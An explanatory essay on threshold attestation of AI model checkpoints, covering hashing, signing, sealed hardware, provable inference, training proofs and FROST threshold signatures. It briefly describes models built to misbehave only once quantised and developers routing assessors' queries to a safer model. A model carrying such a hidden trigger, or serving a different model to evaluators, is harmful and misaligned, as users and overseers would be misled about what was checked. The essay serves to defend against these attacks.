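# Threshold attestation of AI model checkpoints: what agreement among several independent assessors can and cannot guarantee

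## Checkpoints, notaries and quorums

Threshold attestation certifies a statement about an AI model once a set number of separate organisations, for instance three out of five, have signed it. Each organisation signs only after checking the statement against the model or the records of how its developer made it. An organisation that has taken a bribe, had its signing key stolen or made a mistake therefore cannot certify a statement alone. This protection depends on the organisations failing independently. Five assessors that use the same test software, or see only what the same developer lets them see, can all be wrong for the same reason, and their five signatures may then provide little more assurance than one.

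### What outsiders can learn about a model

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at one moment of its training or release. Developers save many checkpoints during training and often keep modifying a model after release, so one product name can cover several checkpoints. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, the Taiwanese technologist Audrey Tang (2026) gave the example of a "Model 4.5" that might be one model today and a different one tomorrow.

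Inspecting the weights does not show an outsider how the model will behave. Someone who has the file can run the model, but can observe its answers only to the inputs they try, and cannot read from the weights what data and steps produced them. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), called machine-learning models inherently opaque for this reason. Publishers who release weights online usually attach a model card, a document describing the model's uses, tests and risks. As Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) observed in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, readers must take the card at face value because nothing prevents the publisher from lying in it.

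The situation is usually worse for the most capable ("frontier") models, because many developers keep the weights private and sell only access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. That information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. They argue that publishing everything would not solve this, because many of the missing details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose that independent experts see the private material and publish conclusions everyone else can rely on, as already happens in other industries. An organisation that examines a model, or the record of how it was made, is an assessor.

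### Hashes, signatures and attestations

An assessor's conclusion is useful only if readers can tell which model it concerns and who reached it. Cryptography supplies a tool for each.

A hash function turns a file into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 letters and digits. It accepts files of up to about 2.3 million terabytes, and a trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up only two terabytes. According to the *Secure Hash Standard* (2012) of the US standards agency NIST, nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given digest, or two different files with the same digest. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the digest, so 64 characters can identify one exact checkpoint. But digests don't show how similar two checkpoints are, because a copy that differs in one unimportant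 digit gets a digest as different from the original's as an unrelated model's would be.

A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. As NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) explains, each signatory has a secret private key and a matching public key. The signatory typically hashes the message and combines the digest with the private key to compute the signature. Anyone can check the result with the public key, and the signatory cannot easily disown it later. This protection lasts only while the private key stays secret, since a thief who copies it can produce signatures that no check can distinguish from the owner's. Credentials do leak. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a search that found 1,681 exposed access tokens for Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, any of which might have let an attacker into someone else's account.

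An attestation is a signed statement that a named checkpoint has a stated property. CoSAI gives the general form as "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". The reader has grounds to believe the statement only if they trust A and have checked the signature. If the statement turns out to be false, the reader trusts A less in future. The signature shows only that someone with A's key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. CoSAI states that signing does not in itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

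Even the claim that nobody can forge a signature now needs a qualification. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Their statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, as The Rupture Brief (2026) points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether a given signature scheme is safe. It does say that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. NIST has already issued two such standards for digital signatures, and anyone designing a certificate from scratch has good reason to start with them.

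### Identity, provenance and safety

CoSAI sorts signed claims about models into integrity claims, provenance claims and claims about any other property. For a checkpoint, the corresponding statements are "this is the file", "the developer made it this way" and "it passed these safety tests". The checks behind these claims differ greatly, even though the signatures look the same.

An assessor can check a checkpoint's identity exactly by computing the file's hash and comparing it with the hash in the statement. If two honest assessors get different answers, one of them has the wrong file or a broken tool. The check covers only the file the assessor has. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, describes a provider who has an auditor certify one model and then deploys another. Users cannot detect the switch, even though the auditor did nothing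 wrong.

Provenance covers which data the developer used, which earlier model it started from, and what it did in between. An assessor who did not observe the training has to rely on records or proofs. An Internet-Draft by Sharif, a proposal circulated through the body that standardises internet protocols, would link the records into a chain from the training data to the model's output, with each attestation containing the hash of the one before. The chain would expose later tampering but would not reveal a false first entry. Proofs would be stronger evidence. In one design that Meiklejohn and colleagues review, the developer hands over a transcript of the training run that lets a verifier confirm that the stated data and procedure led to the stated weights. The verifier also needs the entire training dataset, which few developers would give away. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a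 statement without revealing the information behind it, avoid that problem but require heavy computation, and in 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of none that had been shown to scale to large models. Provenance is a practical concern, and they point to press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training run.

A safety claim has two parts. The first, that a given test ran on a given checkpoint and produced a given score, is a matter of record like the claims above, and hardware can help settle it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs safety benchmarks in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can prove which program and data it ran, though the reader still has to trust the processor's manufacturer. The second part, that the score means the model is safe, is a matter of judgement. Someone has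 to choose the tests, decide how hard to test the model, and judge whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Two competent assessors can differ on all of this without either having made a mistake the other could point to.

The judgement also depends on what the developer reveals. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and the auditor can rule out significant deception only at the top level. In January 2026 they placed the best current practice at level one and considered levels three and four not yet feasible. They also warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the system. A hash helps when the checkpoint changes, because the new checkpoint has a new hash that the old certificate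 does not cover, but it does not detect changes to the software or instructions around the same weights.

A second signature guards against a first assessor who lied or was hacked, whether the claim is about a checkpoint's identity or its safety. For safety claims, it can also add tests that the first assessor did not think of, but only if the second assessor looked for different problems.

### Five notaries, three signatures

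An arrangement with one assessor has a single point of failure, and that assessor can fail through error as well as attack. A US executive order of 2026, EO 14409, set up a classified government assessment of the cyber capabilities of AI models, in which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that this leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch errors. Liu proposed adding federally funded research centres as independent assessors, with the agencies keeping the final decision. An attack caused the failure in 2011, when hackers broke into DigiNotar, one of the companies that issue certificates vouching for the identity of websites. The incident led to a system of public logs in which site owners can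 look for wrongly issued certificates.

Threshold attestation addresses the problem by dividing the power to certify among several assessors. For example, a developer might submit a checkpoint to five organisations, A to E. Each acts as a notary, meaning an assessor that holds a signing key and uses it only for statements it has checked. The developer proposes a statement, such as "the checkpoint with this hash passed this set of safety tests". Each notary examines the evidence and signs or refuses. The certificate is valid once any three have signed, and a user can confirm this without contacting the developer or the notaries.

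The threshold is three, usually written "3 of 5", or "t of n" in general. A quorum is any set of notaries large enough to issue a certificate, so any three, any four or all five can form one, which makes sixteen possible quorums. The notaries can sign separately or use a threshold signature. *FedPoP* (2025) defines a threshold signature as a design in which the signing key exists only as shares, one for each member, and any t members can use their shares to produce a single signature for the group.

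This arrangement faces two threats. One is a compromised notary, which signs or withholds its signature as an attacker wishes because of bribery, coercion or an intrusion into its computers. Under the 3-of-5 rule, an attacker who controls only A and B cannot alone issue a false certificate or block a true one, which C, D and E can still issue. An attacker who controls three notaries can do both. Even with only A and B, the attacker can issue a false certificate if C signs it by honest mistake.

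The other threat is a fault that several notaries share. Suppose A, C and D score the tests with the same program, which counts some dangerous answers as refusals. All three sign in good faith and no key has leaked, but the certificate is false. Attackers can exploit the same weakness from a distance. Meiklejohn and colleagues list several demonstrated attacks on PyTorch and TensorFlow, two software frameworks that much of machine learning runs on, and a corrupted framework would reach every assessor that installed it. Raising the threshold to five makes bribery harder but does not help if all five notaries use the faulty program. The classical theory of quorums assumes that members fail independently, and He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, call that assumption unsafe when the members are language models of the same family.

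### How far anyone has adopted the idea

As of early December 2026, there is no known case of a quorum of notaries certifying a frontier checkpoint, though most of the parts needed to do so exist separately. Publishers have begun to sign their own models. According to CoSAI, every model that the chipmaker NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has been signed, but NVIDIA is the only signer. Hugging Face also lets publishers sign the models they upload, but fewer than 2% of models were signed in the studies that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite.

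Thresholds have also been used for related purposes. He and Yu have a panel of AI reviewers approve individual actions by software agents before they take effect, rather than approve checkpoints. In *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking*, Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas (2026) consider many parties who train a model together and hide a shared mark in its weights. Only a group of at least t parties can reconstruct the key needed to recognise the mark. The threshold therefore controls who may check where the model came from.

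Several assessors have also examined the same frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced outside tests of a Google Gemini model in a sealed computing environment that hid the weights from the evaluators and the questions from Google. OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software coordinated the work, reports that the auditing institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first, then Singapore's AI Safety Institute did. Neither account describes a joint signature or a rule for combining the results. Both evaluations ran through the same software on Google's cloud, so a flaw in the software or the cloud could have affected both. A month later, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories, called on frontier companies to admit several evaluation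 organisations and let them share where their conclusions differ.

The public can seldom check even the simplest of the claims. Proprietary operating systems now commonly have reproducible builds, in which each component has a hash that outsiders can compare, but Tang wrote in August 2026 that frontier model releases have no such identifier. As a first remedy, Tang proposes that developers publish a hash of each deployed snapshot as part of the model's name.

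## How a certificate is tied to one checkpoint

A hash identifies one exact file, but a large model usually consists of several. Developers split the weights into pieces called shards. The model also needs a configuration file, which describes its structure, and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model processes. A change to any of these can change the model's answers, so a certificate has to cover them all.

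### Signing a model made of many files

The usual solution is a manifest, a list of the files with the hash of each. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that uses one, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing program hashes every file, writes the hashes into the manifest and signs the manifest with the publisher's private key, so one signature on a short list protects terabytes of weights. The manifest and signature are stored in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. A recipient hashes their own copies of the files, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature.

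OMS supports several signing methods, and the choice affects how much a valid signature shows about who signed the model. A company can use its own certificate system, a self-signed certificate, or a bare key. It can also sign through Sigstore, an open-source project that ties the signature to an existing login instead of a long-lived key. A self-signed certificate shows only that the holder of some key signed the model. Readers of a threshold certificate would need to know beforehand which key or login belongs to each notary.

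The last step is to log the signed manifest. Sigstore's public service enters signatures in a transparency log, an append-only public record. If a developer gives notaries one manifest and customers another under the same model name, anyone who checks the log can find both.

Maruseac and colleagues gave no hashing times in their announcement, but at one gigabyte a second, a single processor core would take about 33 minutes to hash two terabytes of weights. Sixteen cores working on different shards would take about two minutes, if the storage could supply the files fast enough. Hashing therefore takes very little time compared with training or testing.

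A manifest describes files, not weights, so if a developer divides the same weights into 50 shards instead of 100, the shard hashes all change even though the model computes exactly what it did before. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hashing each layer of a very large model separately and joining the results in a Merkle tree. A program hashes the layer hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash remains. This hash, the root, identifies all the weights. A developer can also prove that one layer of a 96-layer model belongs under the root by showing that layer and about seven hashes, while keeping the remaining layers private. But a layer tree and a file manifest give the same checkpoint different identifiers, so notaries have to agree on one method before they sign.

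The notaries also need the weights, or a trustworthy way to have them hashed. A notary without either can only copy the hash the developer supplies. If no notary computed the hash, five signatures on it provide no more assurance than the developer's own claim.

### Changes the hash does not catch

Developers often quantise a model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The original's certificate does not cover the quantised copy, nor should it, because the copy may behave differently. In *Attestable Audits*, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 51.4% of the questions on a general-knowledge exam correctly, and a 16-bit version 58.9%, although the two runs also allowed different lengths of text. On another test, the share of toxic outputs hardly differed (2.4% and 2.6%).

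Attackers can also exploit quantisation. Sharif cites research in which models built to look harmless at full precision misbehaved once quantised, with a success rate of 88.7%. As a defence, Sharif proposes a signed record that links the two hashes and lists the rounding error in each layer, so that verifiers can reject a copy with unusually large errors. This would catch someone who tampered with the weights during quantisation, but it would probably miss an attacker who designed the original so that ordinary rounding produced the harmful behaviour, because the errors would look normal. Testing the quantised copy itself is safer.

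Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, changes the weights and so changes the hash. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a server loads alongside the original ones, are more troublesome because the original files still match their certificate even though the combined model may behave quite differently. System prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before each conversation, raise the same problem, as do filters that block dangerous requests before they reach the model or dangerous replies before they reach the user. A manifest can list an adapter or a file of instructions, but this shows only that the developer signed it, and the server may still load different or additional components.

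A safety statement should name the whole configuration that was tested, including the hash of the weights and whether the product's filters were on. With its filters on, a product can refuse requests that the model alone would not.

The Future of Life Institute describes a switch from an audited model to a different deployed one. This is easiest when notaries test through the developer's interface and never handle the weights. If the developer recognises the accounts of notaries A to E, it can send their questions to a safer model than the one it sells, and all five will honestly sign, which meets any threshold. An outside evaluator cannot normally confirm that the model it tested is the one the provider serves, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A switch can also happen without any plan to deceive the notaries.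 *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes the temptation for a hosting company to answer with a weaker model because it is cheaper to run.

Sharif would have the server sign each reply, together with hashes of the question and the weights. The signature makes it hard for the provider to disown a reply later, but without hardware attestation of which model was loaded, a dishonest provider could still run one model and sign the hash of another. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider instead supplies a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity while it wrote the reply. Changing the model, prompt or numerical precision changes the fingerprint. The checker needs the weights to recompute it, so the method would suit a notary who holds a copy of them but not an ordinary customer.

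### Running the tests in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment can tie a test score to a hash even when the developer will not show the auditor the weights and the auditor will not show the developer the questions. In *Attestable Audits*, this takes three steps:

1. The sealed environment starts from a published software image and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a message containing that key and a hash of the software it has loaded. It signs with a secret key of its own, which is supposed never to leave the chip.
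2. The developer and the auditor each check the chip's signature and compare the software hash with the published image. The developer then encrypts the weights to the new key, and the auditor encrypts the questions and the scoring program. Only the sealed environment can decrypt them.
3. The environment hashes everything it has received, runs the tests and releases one overall result. The chip signs this result together with the hashes of the weights, questions and program, and the signed record goes into a transparency log.

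The record proves that a specific checkpoint got a certain score on a given set of questions. Because the questions stay secret, the developer cannot train the model on them beforehand. The same design can also ensure that the deployed model is the one that was tested. The developer serves customers from a second sealed environment, which compares the hash of the weights with the logged hash and stops if they differ. Each reply then comes with a signed link to the audit result.

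The prototype ran the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors, because Amazon's sealed cloud environments could not use graphics chips (GPUs), the usual hardware for AI. It produced only 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version on a GPU outside any sealed environment. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The researchers expected GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about five times. In 2025 they noted that this protection did not yet extend across several GPUs, which the largest models need. The 2026 pilot on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which also used a sealed computing environment, suggests that the approach can already handle commercial models.

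### When the hardware is broken

All of this depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack that extracts such keys using a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The parts cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and the attack worked even on fully updated machines with Intel's and AMD's protections. With the stolen keys, the researchers could make AI workloads on Nvidia GPUs appear protected when they were not. Two related attacks on server memory, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier.

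The weakness lies in how the processors encrypt memory, and neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix, SC Media reported. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) explains that this is because physical attacks fall outside what the product promises to resist. Most cloud customers can tolerate that exclusion, since an attacker would have to get into a guarded data centre and open the server. It is unsatisfactory for certifying models, because the machine may belong to the developer the notaries are supposed to be checking, or to that developer's cloud provider.

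Someone with an extracted key can use any computer to sign a message stating that a sealed environment tested a certain checkpoint and found it safe. The signature is genuine, so every notary who relies on that chip family will accept the message. A developer could therefore obtain all five signatures without bribing anyone or stealing any notary's key. Once the theft is discovered, nobody can tell from the messages alone which are forged, so every certificate that relies on the same kind of chip comes into doubt, including those already issued.

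*Attestable Audits* suggests repeating a test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which to trust. This increases the risk of a leak, because each additional environment receives a copy of the weights and an attacker needs to break only one. Repeating the test would also have been a weak defence against TEE.fail, a single attack that defeated Intel's and AMD's protections and, through them, Nvidia's.

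Guarding the building helps against physical attacks but doesn't stop some software attacks. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists new flaws in these technologies every year from 2023 to 2025, including CacheWarp, a purely software attack on AMD's system. Manufacturers can often patch software flaws, and because the chip's signed message covers its firmware, verifiers can reject machines that lack the patch. To protect against physical attacks, notaries would do better to require that the machine be kept at a site that neither the developer nor its cloud provider controls. The developer would then have to trust whoever controls that site.

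### Proving which weights wrote a reply

Cryptographic proofs of inference (running a trained model to produce an answer) do not require a trustworthy chip. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves that a committed set of weights produced a given reply. It uses a zkSNARK, a compact zero-knowledge proof that a computation ran correctly.

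The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fits only one set of weights. For each request, it generates a proof that those weights produced the output from the given input. The customer checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights. If the provider has used a different model, it cannot feasibly produce a proof that passes.

Anthropic and its academic collaborators tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec reports that preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A single Nvidia H100 GPU then proved about 110 tokens a second. A proof for 1,024 tokens was 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 17 seconds. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered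 you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

FlashProve is the largest demonstration with such detailed timings, though another system may be designed for a larger model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework intended to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

Proving a reply still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as generating it, so nobody would prove them all. A provider could instead log a hash of every reply and later prove a random sample. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to 9% to the GPU time. If the provider had used another model for 1% of a million replies, the chance that a sample of 1,000 included none of those replies would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The provider must not know in advance which replies the checker will pick.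 The sample also has to include replies to ordinary customers, since a developer who treats notaries specially would otherwise pass.

FlashProve currently accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). That is enough for a short question and answer but far too little for tests in which a model works on a task for hours. In August 2026, the start-up Attestable announced a competing prover with a limit of 16,000 tokens. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company labelled its published benchmarks alpha results.

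The proofs also require people to trust more software. Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The repository has a fast verifier in C++ and a slow reference verifier in Lean, and the two agreed on every test proof. But the team does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so people still have to compare them by hand. If five notaries all run the C++ verifier, they share whatever bugs it has. On the other hand, FlashProve relies on hash functions, which Anthropic says makes it secure against quantum computers. Sharif acknowledges that the signature method in Sharif's draft is not secure against them.

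FlashProve's commitment is different from the hash in an OMS manifest, so a certificate would also need someone with access to the weights to compute both and confirm that they belong to the same checkpoint.

### Proving how the developer made the weights

Records of training can also use hashes. In Sharif's draft, the developer hashes each training document, joins the hashes in a Merkle tree and signs the root. The developer can later prove to an auditor that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the others. This scheme does not prove that a document was absent or that the developer trained the model on that collection.

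A proof of training would supply this missing connection. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a design for proving pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The design, which they have not built, combines public commitments, an outside witness and spot checks.

Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the procedure by publishing their hashes. An auditor then picks random training examples. The developer runs one training step on them and supplies a "genesis proof" that the step followed the committed procedure. Since the auditor chose the examples after the commitment, the developer could not have prepared the result in advance.

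During training, the GPUs keep hashing their intermediate results, and the developer publishes the hashes in a chain that it cannot later rewrite. A device belonging to the auditor separately records hashes of the traffic between machines. Without these separate records, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place.

The auditor can later challenge any step, and the developer then reruns it from saved weights and proves that randomly chosen numbers match both the published hashes and the correct calculation. The chain ends with a hash of the final weights, which ties the history to one checkpoint. The developer can also commit in advance to limits, such as a maximum amount of computation, and each proof then includes a running total.

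The strength of these spot checks depends on how much a cheating developer has to change. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that checking 4,605 random entries in a set of results has at most about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of missing errors that affect at least 1% of them. By the same arithmetic, the check would miss errors affecting one entry in 10,000 about 63% of the time. The design is therefore much better at exposing a fabricated run or a hidden block of computation than a very small alteration.

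The estimated cost is 2% to 10% of the training budget for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of it pays for making the GPUs produce exactly the same result every time, which they normally do not. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that put the overhead of proving a training run at about 500,000 times. They avoid most of that overhead by having the GPUs redo the calculation outside the proof and proving only that samples of it are correct.

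These figures are still projections. The largest demonstration Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list is VeriLoRA, which proved a single adapter-training step on a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds, using simplified arithmetic. The new design has to prove the arithmetic GPUs actually perform. They list thirteen open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. They think the riskiest problem is proving backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change, for a model with a million weights or more. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

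Even a successful version would at first leave out much of how developers make frontier models. It does not yet cover training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Maverick, which use only some of their weights for each token. It also omits reinforcement learning after pre-training, which shapes how a model responds to people. A notary who signs a statement about that stage of training must still rely on the developer's records or have watched the work.

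## How several notaries make one signature

Three notaries who have checked a statement can each sign it with their own key, so the certificate carries three signatures. They can instead use their shares of a group key to make one threshold signature, which readers check against a single public key.

### Splitting a key into shares

Threshold signatures build on a method from Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a curve of the form a + bx + cx². To share a secret among five people so that any three can recover it, a dealer picks such a curve whose value at x = 0 is the secret, then gives each person its value at a different nonzero x.

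Suppose the secret is 7 and the dealer randomly chooses 3 and 2 as the other coefficients, which gives 7 + 3x + 2x². The dealer works modulo 17, dividing each result by 17 and keeping only the remainder. Real systems use a prime number more than 70 digits long.

| Notary | x | 7 + 3x + 2x² | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 21 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 34 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 51 | 0 |
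| E | 5 | 72 | 4 |

To recover the secret, A, B and C multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and add the results. They get 36 − 12 + 0 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. The multipliers, called Lagrange coefficients, depend only on which notaries take part. A, C and E would use 4, 3 and 11 and get 48 + 0 + 44 = 92, which also leaves 7.

A and B cannot do this alone. They can work out only that the secret is 24 plus C's share, modulo 17. If C's share is 0 the secret is 7, if it is 1 the secret is 8, and so on through all 17 possibilities. Because the dealer chose the coefficients at random, each possibility is as likely as it was before A and B compared their shares. A faster computer would not help them, since their two shares together contain no information about the secret.

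Used by itself, this method would still leave a certificate scheme with a single point of failure. The dealer knows the whole key from the start, and whoever combines the shares to sign something learns it too, so a thief could get the key by breaking into either one's computer.

### Creating the key without a dealer

Distributed key generation removes the dealer. *FROST* (2020), by Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg, describes a version in which every notary deals out shares of its own random secret. A picks a random curve, keeps its value at 1, and privately sends the values at 2, 3, 4 and 5 to B, C, D and E. The others do the same. Each notary then adds up the five values it holds, and the total is its share of the group's key.

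These totals all lie on the sum of the five curves, and the group's private key is the value of that sum at zero. If the notaries' own secrets were 2, 9, 4, 16 and 10, the key would be 41 modulo 17, which is 7. Each notary knows only its own secret, so nobody ever computes the key.

A dishonest notary could send out values that don't lie on one curve, leaving the others with shares that don't work together. To prevent this, each notary publishes a commitment to each of its coefficients. Each commitment is the coefficient multiplied by G, a fixed point on an elliptic curve, which is a mathematical structure whose points can be added together. This multiplication is easy, but recovering the coefficient from the result, known as the discrete logarithm problem, should be infeasible. Because sums of secret numbers correspond to sums of points, the recipients can check their values against the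 commitments without learning the coefficients. The group's public key is the sum of the commitments to the five secrets.

Each notary also has to prove that it knows its own secret. Otherwise, the last one to publish could choose a commitment that cancels out the others.

### Signing with FROST

FROST produces a Schnorr signature, which is easy to divide among several signers because it needs only addition and multiplication. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) set out the full procedure in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, published as RFC 9591.

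A single Schnorr signer with private key s picks a random one-time number r, called a nonce, and computes R = r × G. The signer hashes R with the public key and the message to get a number c, called the challenge, and then computes z = r + c × s. The signature is R and z. To check it, a reader recomputes c and confirms that z × G equals R plus c times the public key. The nonce protects the key, because anyone who knew r could solve the equation for s.

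In FROST, the notaries each compute a part of z:

1. **Commitments.** Each participating notary picks two nonces, d and e, and sends the points d × G and e × G to a coordinator. Notaries can do this before they know what they will sign.
2. **Binding factors.** The coordinator sends everyone the statement and the full list of commitments. Each notary hashes its own number, the statement and the list to get its binding factor, b. Its nonce for this signature is d + b × e. From the same public information, everyone can calculate the combined R and the challenge c.
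3. **Signature shares.** Each notary multiplies its key share by its Lagrange coefficient and by c, adds its nonce, and sends the result to the coordinator. It then deletes d and e.
4. **Aggregation.** The coordinator checks each signature share against public information from the key generation and adds the shares together. The sum is z.

The earlier example with small numbers shows why this works. Suppose that A, B and C sign, that their nonces are 5, 11 and 2, and that the challenge is 2. A computes 5 + 2 × 3 × 12 = 77, which is 9 modulo 17. B computes 11 − 2 × 3 × 4 = −13, which is 4 modulo 17. C's key share is 0, so C sends its nonce, 2. The total is 15. A single signer with the key 7 and the nonce 18, which is 1 modulo 17, would also have computed 1 + 2 × 7 = 15.

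No computer ever assembled the full key, so a thief could not have copied it from any one machine. The coordinator can block a signature but cannot forge one, so it does not need to be trustworthy, and even the developer could fill the role.

The binding factors guard against an attack that Drijvers and colleagues published in 2019 on earlier two-round signing schemes. An attacker who opened many signing sessions at once could see the honest signers' commitments before choosing its own, then combine the signers' answers into a signature on a message they had never approved. In FROST, any change to the statement or to the list of commitments changes every notary's nonce, so answers from different sessions can no longer be combined in this way.

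A notary that reuses its nonces, perhaps after restoring a computer from a backup, can give others enough equations to solve for its key share. A notary that agrees to sign but then sends a wrong number makes the attempt fail. The coordinator can identify that notary, but the others have to start again without it.

### Names and dissents

A FROST signature does not show which of the sixteen possible quorums among A to E made it. In *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022), Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo distinguish such private schemes from accountable ones, in which the signature identifies everyone who signed. A list of separate signatures is the simplest accountable scheme. Boneh and Komlo also propose a hybrid, in which the public cannot see who signed but the holder of a secret tracing key can find out. This would suit a company that wants to keep its internal approvals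 private and still hold its staff responsible for them.

Separate signatures are better for public assessments of AI models. Readers need the names to judge whether the three signers know the subject, have been wrong before, or all rely on the same test software. If a false certificate carried a private signature, all five could deny having signed it, and the two who refused would share the blame.

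Separate keys also limit what corrupt notaries can do. If A, B and C pool their shares of a FROST key, they can work out the whole curve and calculate D's and E's shares. They could then fake records showing that D had taken part. With separate keys they could still issue a false certificate, but only in their own names.

The best argument for hiding the signers is that a developer might punish assessors who refuse to sign, for instance by denying them access to its next model. The hybrid scheme, in which a regulator holds the tracing key, would offer some protection. But it would also prevent customers and researchers, whom the certificate is supposed to inform, from seeing which assessors had approved a model.

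A list of signatures does not by itself record dissent. If D's signature is missing, D may have found a serious danger, may still be testing, or may never have received the request. The developer should register each request in a transparency log before the notaries begin, and each notary should publish a signed answer with its reasons, even when it refuses. Separate signatures also let the notaries sign different statements, whereas a threshold signature requires one text that every signer accepts. For example, A might vouch for tests with the product's filters off, and B for tests with them on.

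The usual advantage of threshold signatures is their small size. A FROST signature on the common Ed25519 curve is 64 bytes, while three separate signatures would take 192. The difference matters for a system that stores millions of signatures, but it matters little for a certificate that covers terabytes of weights. Separate signing is also simpler, although the signers can still be deceived. Thieves have tricked the owners of multi-signature cryptocurrency wallets into signing.

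FROST would be more useful inside each notary. A notary could divide its key among several employees' devices, so that someone who steals one laptop cannot sign in the notary's name. The public would still see which notary had signed.

### Refreshing shares and replacing a notary

An attacker might steal one share this year and two more later. Share refresh, which Herzberg and colleagues proposed in 1995, makes the earlier thefts useless by changing every share without changing the key. The notaries generate new random curves as before, except that each curve equals 0 at zero. Each notary then adds its new values to its old share.

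Suppose the new curves add up to 5x + x². The shares 12, 4, 0, 0 and 4 become 1, 1, 7, 2 and 3. A, B and C can still recover the key, since 3 × 1 − 3 × 1 + 7 = 7. But a thief who combines A's old share with the new shares of B and C gets 36 − 3 + 7 = 40, which is 6 modulo 17, the wrong key.

The notaries have to delete all their old shares, including backups, because any three shares from the same period still reveal the key. A refresh doesn't help if the attacker already has three such shares. The group then needs a new key, and every certificate it signed with the old one is in doubt unless a log shows that the certificate existed before the theft.

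To replace E with a new notary F, three or more of the existing notaries can each split their share among the new group of five. Each member of the new group combines the pieces it receives into a new share of the same key. The group can also change the threshold this way. E's old share doesn't work with the new shares, but E could still combine it with two old shares that other notaries failed to delete.

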